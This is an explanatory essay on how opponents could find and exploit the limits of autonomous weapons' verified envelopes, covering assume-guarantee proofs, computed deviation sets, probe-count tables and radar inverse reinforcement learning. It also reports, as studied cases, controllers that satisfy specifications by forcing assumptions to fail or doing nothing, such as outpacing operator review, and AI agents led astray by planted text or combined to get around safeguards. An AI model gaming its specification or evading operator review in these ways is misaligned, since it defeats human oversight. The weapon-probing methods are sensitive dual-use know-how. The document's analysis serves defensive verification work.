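# Adversaries Who Operate Just Outside a Weapon's Verified Envelope

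## What a verified envelope is and why an opponent would look for its edge

An autonomous weapon can, once switched on, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This is in substance the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, and it includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. Before an armed force fields such a weapon, it wants grounds for believing that the weapon will do what its makers intended with nobody steering it. Engineers supply those grounds through verification, which produces a guarantee, a property they have shown the weapon to have as long as certain assumptions hold. The weapon's verified envelope is the full set of conditions under which they have shown that it has this property.

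Some of the assumptions concern weather or terrain, which do not depend on where the verified envelope ends. Others concern the opponent, which chooses its behaviour to defeat the weapon and so has a reason to look for the envelope's edge.

### Why every guarantee contains an "if"

Verifying a system means determining whether it meets a set of requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) describes several methods. Engineers can sometimes write the requirements in mathematical notation and prove that the system satisfies them. For a more complex system, they may have to prove this about a model instead, a simplified description that keeps the features relevant to the requirements. They can also run many tests on a simulation of the system in its surroundings, which is useful when the real system could hurt someone.

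Each method depends on a description of the world. A proof about a model applies to the machine only as far as the model matches it, and a simulated test covers only the opponents that somebody thought to simulate. Engineers cannot test every situation, because an autonomous system meets too many. As Leahy and colleagues point out, engineers cannot model what they do not know about the system's surroundings, so they rely on expectations about what could happen.

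Stated in full, a guarantee about a weapon has the form "if the opponent stays within these bounds, this property holds". Computer scientists call the study of such conditional guarantees assume-guarantee reasoning. If the opponent leaves the bounds, the guarantee no longer applies, and the weapon may fail or may still work.

Car makers similarly define an "operational design domain", the conditions under which a self-driving function is meant to work, such as certain roads at certain hours. A weapon needs a similar definition that also accounts for the enemy. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a US workshop series, holds that an argument for trusting an autonomous system is useful only in its intended context, which includes the threat model, an account of what attackers may do. It recommends that engineers state explicitly what the argument does and does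 not guarantee. This is sound advice, since a commander has to know when to rely on the weapon, but it also means that good engineering practice produces a document that states plainly where the envelope ends.

### Three boundaries

People easily confuse three limits of a weapon. The engagement envelope is the set of ranges, heights and speeds at which the weapon can physically reach a target. The verified envelope is the set of conditions under which engineers have shown that the guarantee holds. The failure boundary is where the system actually begins to fail.

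A target can be well inside the engagement envelope while the situation lies outside the verified one. A drone 500 metres from a gun is within easy range, but if it is one of a dozen arriving together, perhaps nobody has shown that the gun can engage it in time.

The failure boundary often lies some way beyond the verified envelope, because engineers reason from pessimistic figures and can stop once the weapon meets its requirement, but they may not know how far beyond. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for US procurement staff, a test plan should stress a system at least to the limits of its mission profile (the description of how the force expects to use it), and for some systems beyond normal operating limits. For the other systems, the owner may have tested the envelope well but have only a rough idea of where the weapon would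 fail.

If the engineers' model of the gun or its surroundings is wrong, the failure boundary may lie partly inside the verified envelope. The guarantee is then weaker than its owner thinks, even against an opponent who stays within every bound.

### A gun that stops four craft a minute

As an invented example, suppose a gun guards a harbour against small unmanned aircraft. Its engineers have proved that it stops every incoming aircraft if at most four arrive in any minute and none flies faster than 60 metres a second.

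The proof might go as follows. The gun has a range of 3,600 metres, and a craft flying at 60 metres a second takes 60 seconds to cover that distance. The gun needs at most 15 seconds per craft to turn, aim, fire and check the result. In the worst case the proof covers, four craft arrive together and the gun finishes the last one after 4 × 15 = 60 seconds, just in time. With five, it would need 75 seconds, so the proof covers at most four.

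But 15 seconds is an upper limit, and the real gun is faster. If it takes 13 seconds per craft, it deals with four in 52 seconds but would need 65 for five, so it fails at five. If it takes 9 seconds, it deals with six in 54 seconds and fails at seven. The engineers' statement is true in either case.

Assume that craft are expensive and that one getting through is enough to sink the ship in the harbour. An opponent who hasn't read the guarantee might send one craft, then two together, then three, until something gets through. One who has read it skips the first four waves, which cannot work, and starts with a wave of five. The table counts every craft sent, up to and including the first successful wave.

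| What the opponent knows at the start | Craft sent if the gun fails at five | Craft sent if the gun fails at seven |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 28 |
| The guarantee | 5 | 18 |
| The failure boundary | 5 | 7 |

If the gun fails against a wave of five, reading the guarantee is as useful to the opponent as knowing the gun's actual limit, and the first attack succeeds. If the gun fails at seven, the opponent still saves the ten craft that smaller waves would have wasted, but loses eleven in waves of five and six before an attack succeeds. An opponent who mistakes the limit of the guarantee for the limit of this gun and keeps sending waves of five loses all sixty craft in twelve waves.

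So the harm from a leak depends on the margin between the verified envelope and the failure boundary. When engineers narrow that margin, the guarantee becomes more useful to the harbour's commander, but also to an attacker who reads it. Suppose they study the 9-second gun more closely and prove that it never takes longer than 10 seconds. They can now guarantee six craft a minute, and anyone who reads the new guarantee gets through with the first wave of seven.

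An opponent with plenty of cheap craft could send ten at once and get through either gun without having read anything, so knowing the limit matters most to an opponent who has few craft or expects only one chance at surprise. The sentence also sets two limits, one on the number of craft and one on their speed, and the opponent can choose whichever is easier to exceed. Four craft flying together at 70 metres a second are within reach for only about 51 seconds. The 13-second gun needs 52 seconds to stop all four, so one gets through even though the opponent never exceeded four a minute. The 9-second gun could stop four at speeds up to 100 metres a second.

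### Accident and choice

Assumptions can also fail by chance. Five craft may arrive in one minute because two launch crews, who know nothing about the gun, happened to fire at the same time. The gun's owner can estimate how likely that is. If the log covers 1,000 attack minutes and two of them had more than four arrivals, the rate is about 0.2 per cent. If none did, a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the rate below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The owner can then decide whether that rate is tolerable.

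Civilian safety engineering largely works this way. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring a vehicle to have fewer than one accident per million hours of operation in daylight on major highways. Engineers of conventional systems turn such a figure into reliability targets for the sensors, actuators and control system. The calculation is reasonable because future traffic will roughly resemble past traffic, and hardly anyone is manipulating traffic to make the car fail.

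The calculation for the gun has the same hidden premise, which no longer holds once an opponent learns that the limit is four. The log contained no waves of five because the opponent had no reason to prefer five to three. Now the opponent has a reason, and waves of five can go from never occurring to making up every attack within a week. Nobody could have forecast this from any amount of past data, because the data came from an opponent who did not know the limit.

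The log still has some value as evidence of the opponent's means, such as what craft it owns and how well its crews can time a launch. An opponent that has never managed to fly three craft together will probably not manage five next week. But the owner cannot say how likely the opponent is to cross the edge without also judging what the opponent knows and what it would lose and gain by crossing.

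An opponent may want the harbour gun to fire at the wrong boat as much as it wants the gun to miss the right one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a letter in which US senator Ruben Gallego warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly-fire or civilian-harm incidents, because American forces could then lose their bases or overflight rights in the host country. The questions published by Gallego's office include whether the Pentagon has assessed efforts of this kind. The letter is an argument about incentives and isn't evidence that anyone has done this.

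Engineers have not settled how much of civilian practice still works when an opponent chooses the conditions a system faces, rather than meeting them by accident. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) favour reusing methods from the car, factory and energy industries, but they say that engineers must still validate those methods under adversarial conditions that civilian development never anticipated.

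### Two routes to the assumptions

An opponent can learn a weapon's assumptions through disclosure, which means obtaining them in words or numbers from a leak, a published specification, a captured manual or a spy. The opponent can also infer the weapon's limits from its behaviour, either by watching it in use or by probing it, which means acting on it to see how it responds.

Disclosure usually reveals the verified envelope, while inference narrows down the failure boundary. A stolen test report on the harbour gun contains the number four, but someone who watches the gun under attack learns five or seven, because it fires at its real speed regardless of what its engineers proved. Documents can be out of date or planted, and observation takes time and sometimes results in lost craft. An opponent is better placed with both than with either alone, as in the middle row of the table, where the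 document determines where the probing starts. Secrecy directly limits disclosure but only partly limits inference, since a gun that has to fire in the opponent's sight reveals something about its performance each time.

### What US policy requires

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires enough verification and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give sufficient confidence that they will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

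The department's definition of failure lists malfunctions and coding errors alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys, and the department asks designers to minimise the probability of failure from all of them. An engineer can estimate that probability from records when the cause is accidental, but it is much less clear what number the designer should minimise when an enemy chooses the cause.

The department also treats expected countermeasures as part of what senior officials approve. A modified weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures expected against it differ substantially from those in the original approval. If the weapon stays the same but its opponents change, the directive relies on monitoring to identify when the surroundings have shifted enough to call for more testing. The harbour gun might escape the senior review, because the directive exempts human-supervised weapons that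 defend manned installations against saturation attacks and fire only on materiel targets, such as drones. The testing requirements would still apply to it.

This wording dates from January 2023 and is under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ended on September 3, so a new text is due if it is not already in force. Even annual reviews are slow compared with the war in Ukraine, where rapid software changes can influence battlefield outcomes within months, according to Sofia and colleagues. The assumptions about the opponent in each weapon's test plan have to keep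 pace with software changes, even if policy perhaps does not.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the danger

It is easy to construct an example of the danger with invented numbers. Determining whether real opponents find real edges, and how quickly, takes several kinds of evidence. Formal theory can establish exactly what a proof leaves open when an assumption fails, but it cannot predict how often anyone will take advantage. Mathematical models and simulations of inference can show how much an opponent could learn by watching or probing, if the modelled opponent resembles a real one. Controlled experiments can test whether a published guarantee helps an attacker and whether repairs hold, but mostly on software in a laboratory.

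Field observation, especially of Russian attacks on Ukrainian air defences, covers real weapons and opponents who adapt under fire, but outsiders can see tactics change without being able to tell what the attacker knew or how it found out. Historical records are better on this point because archives and captured papers sometimes show what one side had learned about the other's equipment, and how. However, the weapons are older and simpler, and the cases that reached the archives may not be typical. A comparison with the way AI systems get around prohibitions in their goals can suggest mechanisms to look for, but it is not evidence of how often either problem occurs.

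## Formal theory: what a proof leaves open when its assumptions fail

The basic claim about a verified system is written C ∥ E ⊨ P, which means "C, running together with E, satisfies P". C is the system, such as the software that controls a weapon. E is a model of its environment, which for a weapon includes whatever the engineers think the opponent may do. P is the property they want. The claim implies nothing about an environment that can do things E cannot. Researchers can sometimes compute how far the real environment may differ from E before P fails, and an opponent would also like to know that limit.

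### Half a proof and a forecast

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits verification into two parts, using an assumption A about the environment. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives the classical rule. If a system C satisfies a property P in any environment that satisfies A, and the actual environment satisfies A, then C and its actual environment together satisfy P.

Engineers use the rule to check large programs one part at a time. The "environment" of each part is the rest of the program, which they can also check. A weapon's engineers can prove the first premise in the same way, but they can only predict whether the second is true, because the opponent decides that.

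Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, make the general point that nobody can establish a contract's assumptions until the environment is fixed. They propose software that monitors the environment after deployment and raises an alarm when an assumption fails. A weapon's environment includes an opponent and so never becomes fixed, which means the weapon would need such a monitor for as long as it is in service.

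The statement "if A then G" is false only when the assumption A is true and the guarantee G is false. If A is false, the statement is true whether or not G holds, and logicians call it vacuously true. For example, "if at most four craft arrive, the gun stops them all" remains true when five arrive and the gun stops none. An inquiry after such an attack could recheck every line of the proof and find no mistake.

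### Controllers built to the letter of the specification

This gap can do more harm when a computer designs the controller. In reactive synthesis, engineers specify assumptions and guarantees, and an algorithm builds a controller that meets the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) that nothing in this goal makes the algorithm favour a controller that still works after an assumption has failed. Their example is a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st appears, the controller could ignore that plane or respond a bit more slowly. But a controller that stops serving every plane also satisfies the specification, and the algorithm may produce it if, say, its circuit is smaller.

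A gun designed by hand usually has some safety margin, but an automatically built controller may have none. It can fail as soon as conditions leave its verified envelope, because nothing in the specification required it to work beyond that point.

A controller can also cause its assumptions to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured, and can keep the promise by injuring a player. In their formal version, a controller must answer every request at the next step. The environment must keep making requests but may not repeat one until it receives an answer. A controller that never answers makes it impossible for the environment to do both, so the assumption fails and the specification is satisfied. Bloem and colleagues accept that this may be what a designer wants against a pure adversary, but a weapon's environment also includes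 its own crew. If a specification assumed that operators review each target within ten seconds, a controller would satisfy it by presenting targets too quickly for anyone to review.

Designers can test whether a controller can "win" by forcing an assumption to fail. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, add an impossible guarantee to the specification, so the controller can then win only by forcing such a failure. In a scenario with two robots on a grid, they found positions where one robot could trap the other against the top row and so break the assumption that the other would eventually move. After they reworded the assumption, the positions disappeared.

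They also measure how many violations a controller can tolerate. They expected a delivery robot's controller to tolerate one, but the tool reported five. The specification didn't require the robot to ever declare itself ready, so the robot could avoid having to deliver anything by never doing so. When they added that requirement, the figure fell to one. So a high tolerance can just mean that the specification lets the system do nothing.

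### Remedies, and what an informed opponent does to them

Bloem and colleagues want a controller to be correct when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying in situations that a worst-case environment would make hopeless, and help the environment meet the assumptions where possible. They compare ten alternatives to the plain implication and conclude that none achieves all four goals. Most of their examples involve environments that are careless or unlucky, and the ranking of the alternatives changes if the environment is an enemy who has read the design.

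One remedy, strict implication, forbids the controller from breaking certain guarantees before the environment has broken an assumption. This rules out some versions of the coach's trick but leaves the controller free to do anything once that happens. Error-resilient synthesis produces a controller that tolerates up to k violations, as long as a quiet period follows in which it can recover. An opponent who knows k can commit one more violation or prevent the quiet period, so the verified envelope is larger but still limited.

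Robust synthesis looks more useful against an informed opponent. It limits how badly the guarantees fail in proportion to how badly the assumptions fail, with both measured, for example, by the number of time steps in which they are violated. An opponent who violates the assumptions slightly can then cause only a slight failure. This limit is very useful to a force that can absorb small failures, but much less useful to a ship that one hit will sink.

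Other remedies rely on the environment not producing the worst case. Best-effort strategies keep working towards a goal that a perfect adversary could block, and Markov decision processes treat the environment as a random process with known probabilities. An opponent who knows the design can choose the worst case every time. Best-effort strategies are still worth having, because many opponents don't know the design that well, but they don't belong in the guarantee. A controller can also hand over to a human operator when the environment starts to follow a strategy that could defeat the controller. An opponent might exploit this by repeatedly starting such a strategy until the operators stop paying attention.

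### Computing the envelope

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, ask how much the environment can change before a given system stops being safe. They describe the system C, the environment E and the safety property P as finite-state machines, each a set of states with labelled transitions between them. A deviation is a set of transitions added to E, representing things an operator or attacker might do that the original model left out. Removing transitions from E cannot make a safe system unsafe, because P requires only that something bad never happens.

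The result, called Δ, is the set of the largest deviations that the system tolerates. There can be several, since a system may tolerate either of two additions but not both. In the toy example, the environment performs an action once and the property allows it twice. This leaves room for one more occurrence, which the three members of Δ use in different ways.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add every possible transition to E, run the result with C, and keep track of whether P has failed. This gives a map of every route to an error.
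2. Discard the states from which the original environment could already reach an error, since no choice of deviation would make those safe.
3. For each possible subset of the remaining states, delete the added transitions that lead out of it. The algorithm may not delete an original transition, so it first drops any state that an original transition would carry out of the subset. The added transitions that survive form a tolerated deviation.
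4. Throw away every deviation that is contained in a larger one.

The user can also supply a constraint on what is physically possible, which keeps impossible actions out of the answer. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the models. The plain algorithm exceeded a five-minute limit on every case study, but a version that skips redundant subsets finished each one in under five seconds on a laptop. The models were small, with at most 105 states for the controller.

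The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients through overdoses. In the model, a nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and fires. P requires the flattener to be in place whenever an X-ray fires. Ordinary verification passes both the Therac-25 and its safer predecessor, the Therac-20, because both satisfy P if the nurse follows the procedure. They differ in Δ, since the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who selects electron mode, presses the "up" key and switches to X-ray, while no member of the Therac-25's Δ allows this. If the nurse does this on the Therac-25 and fires before the flattener has rotated into place, the patient receives the unflattened beam. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the software to block all keystrokes until the rotation was complete, which made the design as robust as the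 Therac-20.

The voting machine's procedure assumes that a voter confirms the choice before leaving the booth. If the voter leaves early, a corrupt official can walk in, press "back" and change the vote, as officials did in an American election fraud. The computation showed that the machine tolerates no deviation in which a voter enters a password and leaves without confirming, a weakness the officials had already found without any computation.

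A model of the fare gates for London's Oyster card tolerated no deviation from its stated assumption. For example, a passenger who taps in with one card and out with another ends up with an incomplete journey. A pump that dispenses pain medicine tolerated some changes in the order of the nurse's steps, but not someone unexpectedly unplugging it.

### One step outside

Δ also contains the information an attacker needs. By definition, every physically possible deviation that the system tolerates lies inside some member of Δ. So a possible deviation that lies inside no member must break P, and at least one finite sequence of events, called a counterexample, leads from the starting state to the error. An opponent could try to carry out that sequence.

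Finding the smallest such deviation takes little work. Suppose three things can be added to the model of an air-defence system: low flight, jamming and decoys. Δ has two members, one containing low flight and jamming and the other containing only decoys. The smallest deviations that fit inside neither member are decoys with low flight and decoys with jamming. A reader of Δ therefore learns that each addition is harmless alone and which pairs are not.

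Such a counterexample may not hold for the real machine, which may survive something that defeats its model. The attack may also need timing that no crew can manage. The method adds transitions only between states and actions already listed, so the analysis does not cover an opponent who invents a new kind of action.

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) study controllers that learn by trial and error in a simulator. A deviation is a change in a numerical parameter, such as how sharply a car responds to its steering. They define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which no run violates the requirement. They judge that computing this set exactly is intractable, so they search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation. An outer search proposes deviations, and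 for each one, an inner search looks for a run that violates the requirement.

All six test systems had violations. On a scale where zero is normal operation, the nearest failure found was at 0.020 for a simulated lunar lander and at 0.256 for a pole balanced on a cart. An existing tool, also limited to 10,000 simulations, found no failure for the lander. A designer who had used only that tool might have thought the lander had a comfortable margin.

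Zhang and colleagues look for small deviations because these are more likely to occur by accident. An opponent would often want small deviations too, since they tend to take less effort and be harder to notice. The search doesn't require knowledge of the controller's inner workings, so anyone with a copy of the controller and a good simulator could run it.

### Why a tight envelope costs more to lose

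If a proof shows that a system works up to one point and a counterexample shows that it fails at another, the failure boundary lies between them. Knowing the proven limit helps an opponent in a very different way from knowing the counterexample.

Suppose a defence's limit is a whole number from 1 to 20, and an attack succeeds if its size exceeds the limit. The limit is 12, but the opponent considers all twenty values equally likely.

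| What the opponent has read | Limits still possible | Chance, as the opponent sees it, that the smallest attack not ruled out works | Smallest attack sure to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 20 | 1 in 20 | 21 |
| A proof up to 4 | 4 to 20 | 1 in 17 | 21 |
| A proof up to 10 | 10 to 20 | 1 in 11 | 21 |
| A proof up to 12 | 12 to 20 | 1 in 9 | 21 |
| A proof up to 12 and a failure at 13 | 12 | Certain | 13 |

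A conservative proof lets the opponent skip some attacks that would fail, but it doesn't reduce the size of attack needed to be certain of success. The proof up to 12 happens to be tight, but a careful reader would still think that an attack of 13 will probably fail. An opponent who can risk a failed attempt will try 13 and find that it succeeds. One who has a single chance needs to know beforehand that the proof is tight, and can learn this only from the counterexample.

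The best verification identifies both the environments in which P holds and those in which it fails. For systems with finitely many states, *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a "weakest assumption" that covers every environment in which P holds, and an algorithm can construct it. P therefore fails in every environment outside that assumption. Δ is exact in the same way within its model. Leaking either one therefore does far more damage than leaking a conservative envelope for the same weapon.

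In practice, many envelopes will stay conservative even if engineers want wider ones. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, show that when no controller can meet a guarantee, there is sometimes no unique weakest assumption that would make it achievable. In other cases finding one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. For programs with infinitely many states, *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* gives an example whose weakest assumption no finite-state machine can express. Engineers can settle for an assumption that is sufficient but not necessarily the weakest. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes a method that proposes conditions on a system's inputs and then proves that the system meets its requirement under them. Such conditions are sound, but they may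 exclude many inputs that the system would have handled correctly.

### Whether the defender gains first

A natural reply is that the defender can run the computation first, find the counterexample and repair the weapon before any opponent hears of it. The Therac-25 model supports this, since the comparison exposed a fault that a software change then removed without expensive hardware. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest using the violations they find to retrain the controller or build a monitor.

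A repair succeeds completely if the repaired system tolerates everything the opponent can physically do. The opponent then can't reach the edge of the envelope, and the owner could publish the proof. Otherwise, the repair moves the edge, and the new envelope has a new nearest counterexample. The owner still gains if the new counterexample is harder to carry out. But some limits come from hardware, such as a pump's battery or a gun's turning speed, and software changes won't shift them far.

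Repairs can also conflict. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu that finds which assumptions can be violated without the controller failing. When tolerating one violation makes the controller less able to tolerate another, the method lists the best available compromises. The designer has to choose one, and an opponent who learns the choice knows which assumption to attack.

If no repair is available, the owner can at least try to notice when the weapon has left its envelope. Leahy and colleagues caution that a monitor can detect a failure without being able to decide how to respond. A monitor might register that a vehicle no longer brakes as hard as it should, but someone still has to decide whether it should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether. They found less work on specifying reasonable behaviour when the desired behaviour is no longer achievable.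 They also want methods for distinguishing a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of that envelope is wrong.

An opponent can exploit a weapon's fallback, which is what the weapon does when an assumption in its proof fails. If a gun shuts down to avoid firing on the wrong target, an opponent who can easily break the assumption can switch the gun off. If the gun keeps firing, the proof no longer guarantees its behavior. Engineers would have to verify the fallback against the same opponent, and that proof would rest on its own assumptions.

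### Systems whose envelope is hard to draw at all

So far the engineers have been able to write A down. That is harder with agentic AI systems, which pursue goals over many steps using tools and stored memory. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. These systems are part of command and control, the work of directing forces, and their output can affect the choice of targets.

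In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions that testers using established methods make about the system under test, and they argue that agentic systems weaken all of them. For example, testers assume that they can specify the system's inputs in advance, that repeated runs come from one stable process, and that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change.

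Some of their reasons concern the basis of assume-guarantee reasoning. The classical rule needs a stated assumption at the boundary between one part and the next. AI agents often pass each other ordinary language generated while the system is running, so there may be no specification to check. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which separate safety results for two AI models did not carry over to the pair. Each model complied with malicious requests less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who combined the two obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

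Memory causes a different problem, because an agent that carries its own conclusions from one watch to the next may behave differently after a month even though nobody has changed its software. Its test evidence then goes out of date without any record. This makes a stolen test report less useful to an opponent, but it also means the owner no longer knows where the envelope is. An opponent may even help move the envelope by planting text in the outside sources these agents consult, since the agents can mistake it for instructions.

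Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that a system is trustworthy in one defined role. They would adapt the self-driving industry's practice of declaring an operating domain and sampling tests from it. They concede that a battlefield is hard to describe this way and that command and control faces a uniquely adversarial environment. They also suggest a contract that an agent satisfies with at least a stated probability. That probability depends on which situations arise, so it has the same weakness as an accident rate when an opponent chooses them.

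Their findings come from documents and reasoning, without operational tests, and classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. But they treat knowledge of a system's limits as sensitive. They write in a footnote that the thresholds at which a monitor flags unusual behaviour, like any decision boundary testers have characterised, should be "protected from being learned".

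## Theory and simulation: inferring a weapon's limits from how it behaves

An opponent who never sees a test report can still work out a weapon's limits by probing it and recording how it responds. In easy cases, simple arithmetic gives the number of attempts needed. A more elaborate theory covers weapons that adapt to what they observe, and researchers have so far tested it in simulation.

### Counting probes

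Suppose a weapon reacts to any object that appears within a fixed distance, and an opponent knows only that this distance is between 0 and 10 km. The opponent can make an object appear at a chosen distance and note whether the weapon reacts. If it reacts to an object at 5 km, the limit is at least 5 km, and if it doesn't, the limit is less. Each later probe goes in the middle of the remaining range and halves the uncertainty again. Seven probes narrow the range from 10 km to about 78 m, and seven more narrow it to less than a metre.

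This assumes that every answer is correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, all seven are right only 48 per cent of the time. An opponent who repeats each probe five times and takes the majority answer raises this to 94 per cent, but needs 35 probes. If three answers in ten are wrong, similar confidence takes about thirty repeats at each step, or more than 200 probes.

The weapon may also destroy every object it reacts to. An opponent with only one object to lose then has to start at the far end and move in 100 m at a time, because the first reaction ends the search. An opponent who can lose a second object needs far fewer probes.

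| Objects the opponent can afford to lose | Probes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 7 |

Adding dimensions raises the number of probes much faster. Three separate limits on distance, height and speed would take 21 probes. But if the distance limit varies with height and speed in a way the opponent can't predict, a separate search at each combination of ten heights and ten speeds takes 700. An opponent rarely needs to map the whole limit, though, since one weak spot may be enough.

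The owner can also move the limit. If it can shift by up to 100 m in either direction between probes, the opponent can't narrow the interval containing it to less than 200 m by halving, because each shift adds 200 m of uncertainty. If the owner resets the limit completely after every five probes, the opponent never narrows the interval to less than about 310 m.

These figures assume that the opponent gets only a yes or a no from each probe. Someone who times the harbour gun from the first section can do much better. An observer who knows that craft stay within its range for 60 seconds and sees the faster gun deal with two in 18 seconds can calculate that it will stop six and fail at seven, without ever sending more than two. Footage, such as the video that drone crews take of air-defence positions in Ukraine, may be enough for this. The calculation assumes that the gun takes as long per craft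 in a large wave as in a small one, so it will be wrong if, for example, the barrel overheats after four shots.

### Reconstructing what a radar optimises

The fullest theory of model-based inference concerns "cognitive" radars, which adjust their settings, such as the waveform they transmit or how often they revisit a target, in response to what they observe. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) examines how someone who observes an enemy radar's emissions could tell whether it is optimising something, and what. Working out a system's objective from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Krishnamurthy (2025) sets out the theory at length in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

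The observer flies a drone and interacts with the radar over many rounds. The theory uses three quantities:

- The probe αₖ is a list of positive numbers that describes the drone's manoeuvres in round k, roughly how unpredictably it moves in each direction.
- The response βₖ is a list of the same length that gives the precision with which the radar measures each direction.
- The utility function U(β) is a score for each possible response. It rises whenever any entry of β rises, and the observer doesn't know it.

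The radar's precision is limited because measuring more accurately makes the radar easier to detect or leaves it less capacity for other targets. The theory expresses this limit as a budget constraint, αₖ·β ≤ 1, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In each round, the radar picks the response with the highest utility that satisfies this constraint.

The mathematics comes from consumer economics, where α is a list of prices, β is a basket of goods and the shopper has one dollar to spend. Economists call the method revealed preference, because a shopper who buys one basket when they could have afforded another reveals that they prefer the first.

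As an invented example, suppose that in the first probe each unit of precision uses 0.2 of the radar's budget in one direction and 0.1 in the other, and that the second probe swaps these rates. One radar responds with (4, 2) and then (2, 4), using its whole budget each time. In the first round, (2, 4) would have used only 0.8 of the budget, so if the radar is maximising a utility function, (4, 2) must have higher utility. In the second round, (4, 2) would have used only 0.8, so (2, 4) must have higher utility. No utility function can meet both conditions, so the observer can conclude that this radar isn't maximising one. A second radar responds with (3, 4) and then (4, 3). Each response would have exceeded the budget in the other round, using 1.1 times the available amount, so there is no contradiction.

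The economist Sydney Afriat turned this check into a general test in 1967. As Krishnamurthy states the theorem, a utility function can explain the data exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ, one of each per round, such that for every pair of rounds k and s:

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ)

Here φₖ is the utility that the radar reached in round k, and λₖ is the value of a little extra budget in that round. The inequalities mean that the response from round s can be better than the response from round k only if it would have used more budget in round k, and then by at most λₖ times the extra budget. For the first radar, the inequalities require φ₂ to be at least 0.2λ₁ below φ₁ and φ₁ to be at least 0.2λ₂ below φ₂, which is impossible.

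When the inequalities have a solution, the observer can plug it into a formula for a utility function that fits everything observed:

Û(β) = the smallest value, over all rounds k, of φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ)

Each round sets an upper limit on how good any response can be, and the formula takes the lowest limit. For the second radar, setting every φ and λ to 1 works. Û(β) is then the smaller of 0.2b₁ + 0.1b₂ and 0.1b₁ + 0.2b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the two entries of β.

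The observer can now predict the radar's next move. Suppose that under a third probe, each unit of precision in either direction uses 0.125 of the budget, so the radar has eight units to divide between the two directions. It could repeat either of its earlier choices, (3, 4) or (4, 3), with one unit left over, so whatever it picks must be better than both. That pick must have exceeded the budget in the first two rounds, or the radar would have chosen it then, and this is true only if each direction gets more than two units. Two observations have therefore narrowed the range for the first direction from 0–8 units to 2–6. The particular function Û predicts four units in each direction.

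Many utility functions fit the same data, and any rescaling that keeps the ranking of responses fits equally well. Krishnamurthy therefore considers a single best estimate not useful and works with the whole set of functions that fit. N rounds give about N² linear inequalities in 2N unknowns, so fifty rounds give roughly 2,500 inequalities, which ordinary software solves quickly.

The same method applies to a radar that divides its beam among several drones. Here the probe describes how precisely the radar can already predict each drone's position, and the response is the fraction of time it spends on each. An observer who reconstructs the radar's utility function can predict which drone it will neglect. Krishnamurthy also extends the test to networks, where it can show whether several radars are coordinating, even if the observer sees only their total output and a lower bound on each one's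 share.

### From objectives to limits

A radar's utility function describes its objective, not the limits that an opponent looking for a failure boundary wants to know. In this theory the limit is the budget, which the observer has so far known in advance.

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) reverses the problem. The observer knows what the radar maximises, for example the strength of its signal relative to interference and noise, but not its resource constraint. The observer transmits interference to influence the radar. If another response would have scored better in a given round and the radar didn't use it, the observer infers that the resource constraint ruled that response out. Inequalities like Afriat's, with the direction reversed, then give a set of constraints that fit the data.

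This is the closest the radar work comes to inferring a weapon's limits, but the result is a limit on resources such as transmitted power, not a verified envelope. To work out the envelope from that limit, an opponent would also need to know how the rest of the weapon uses the radar's measurements.

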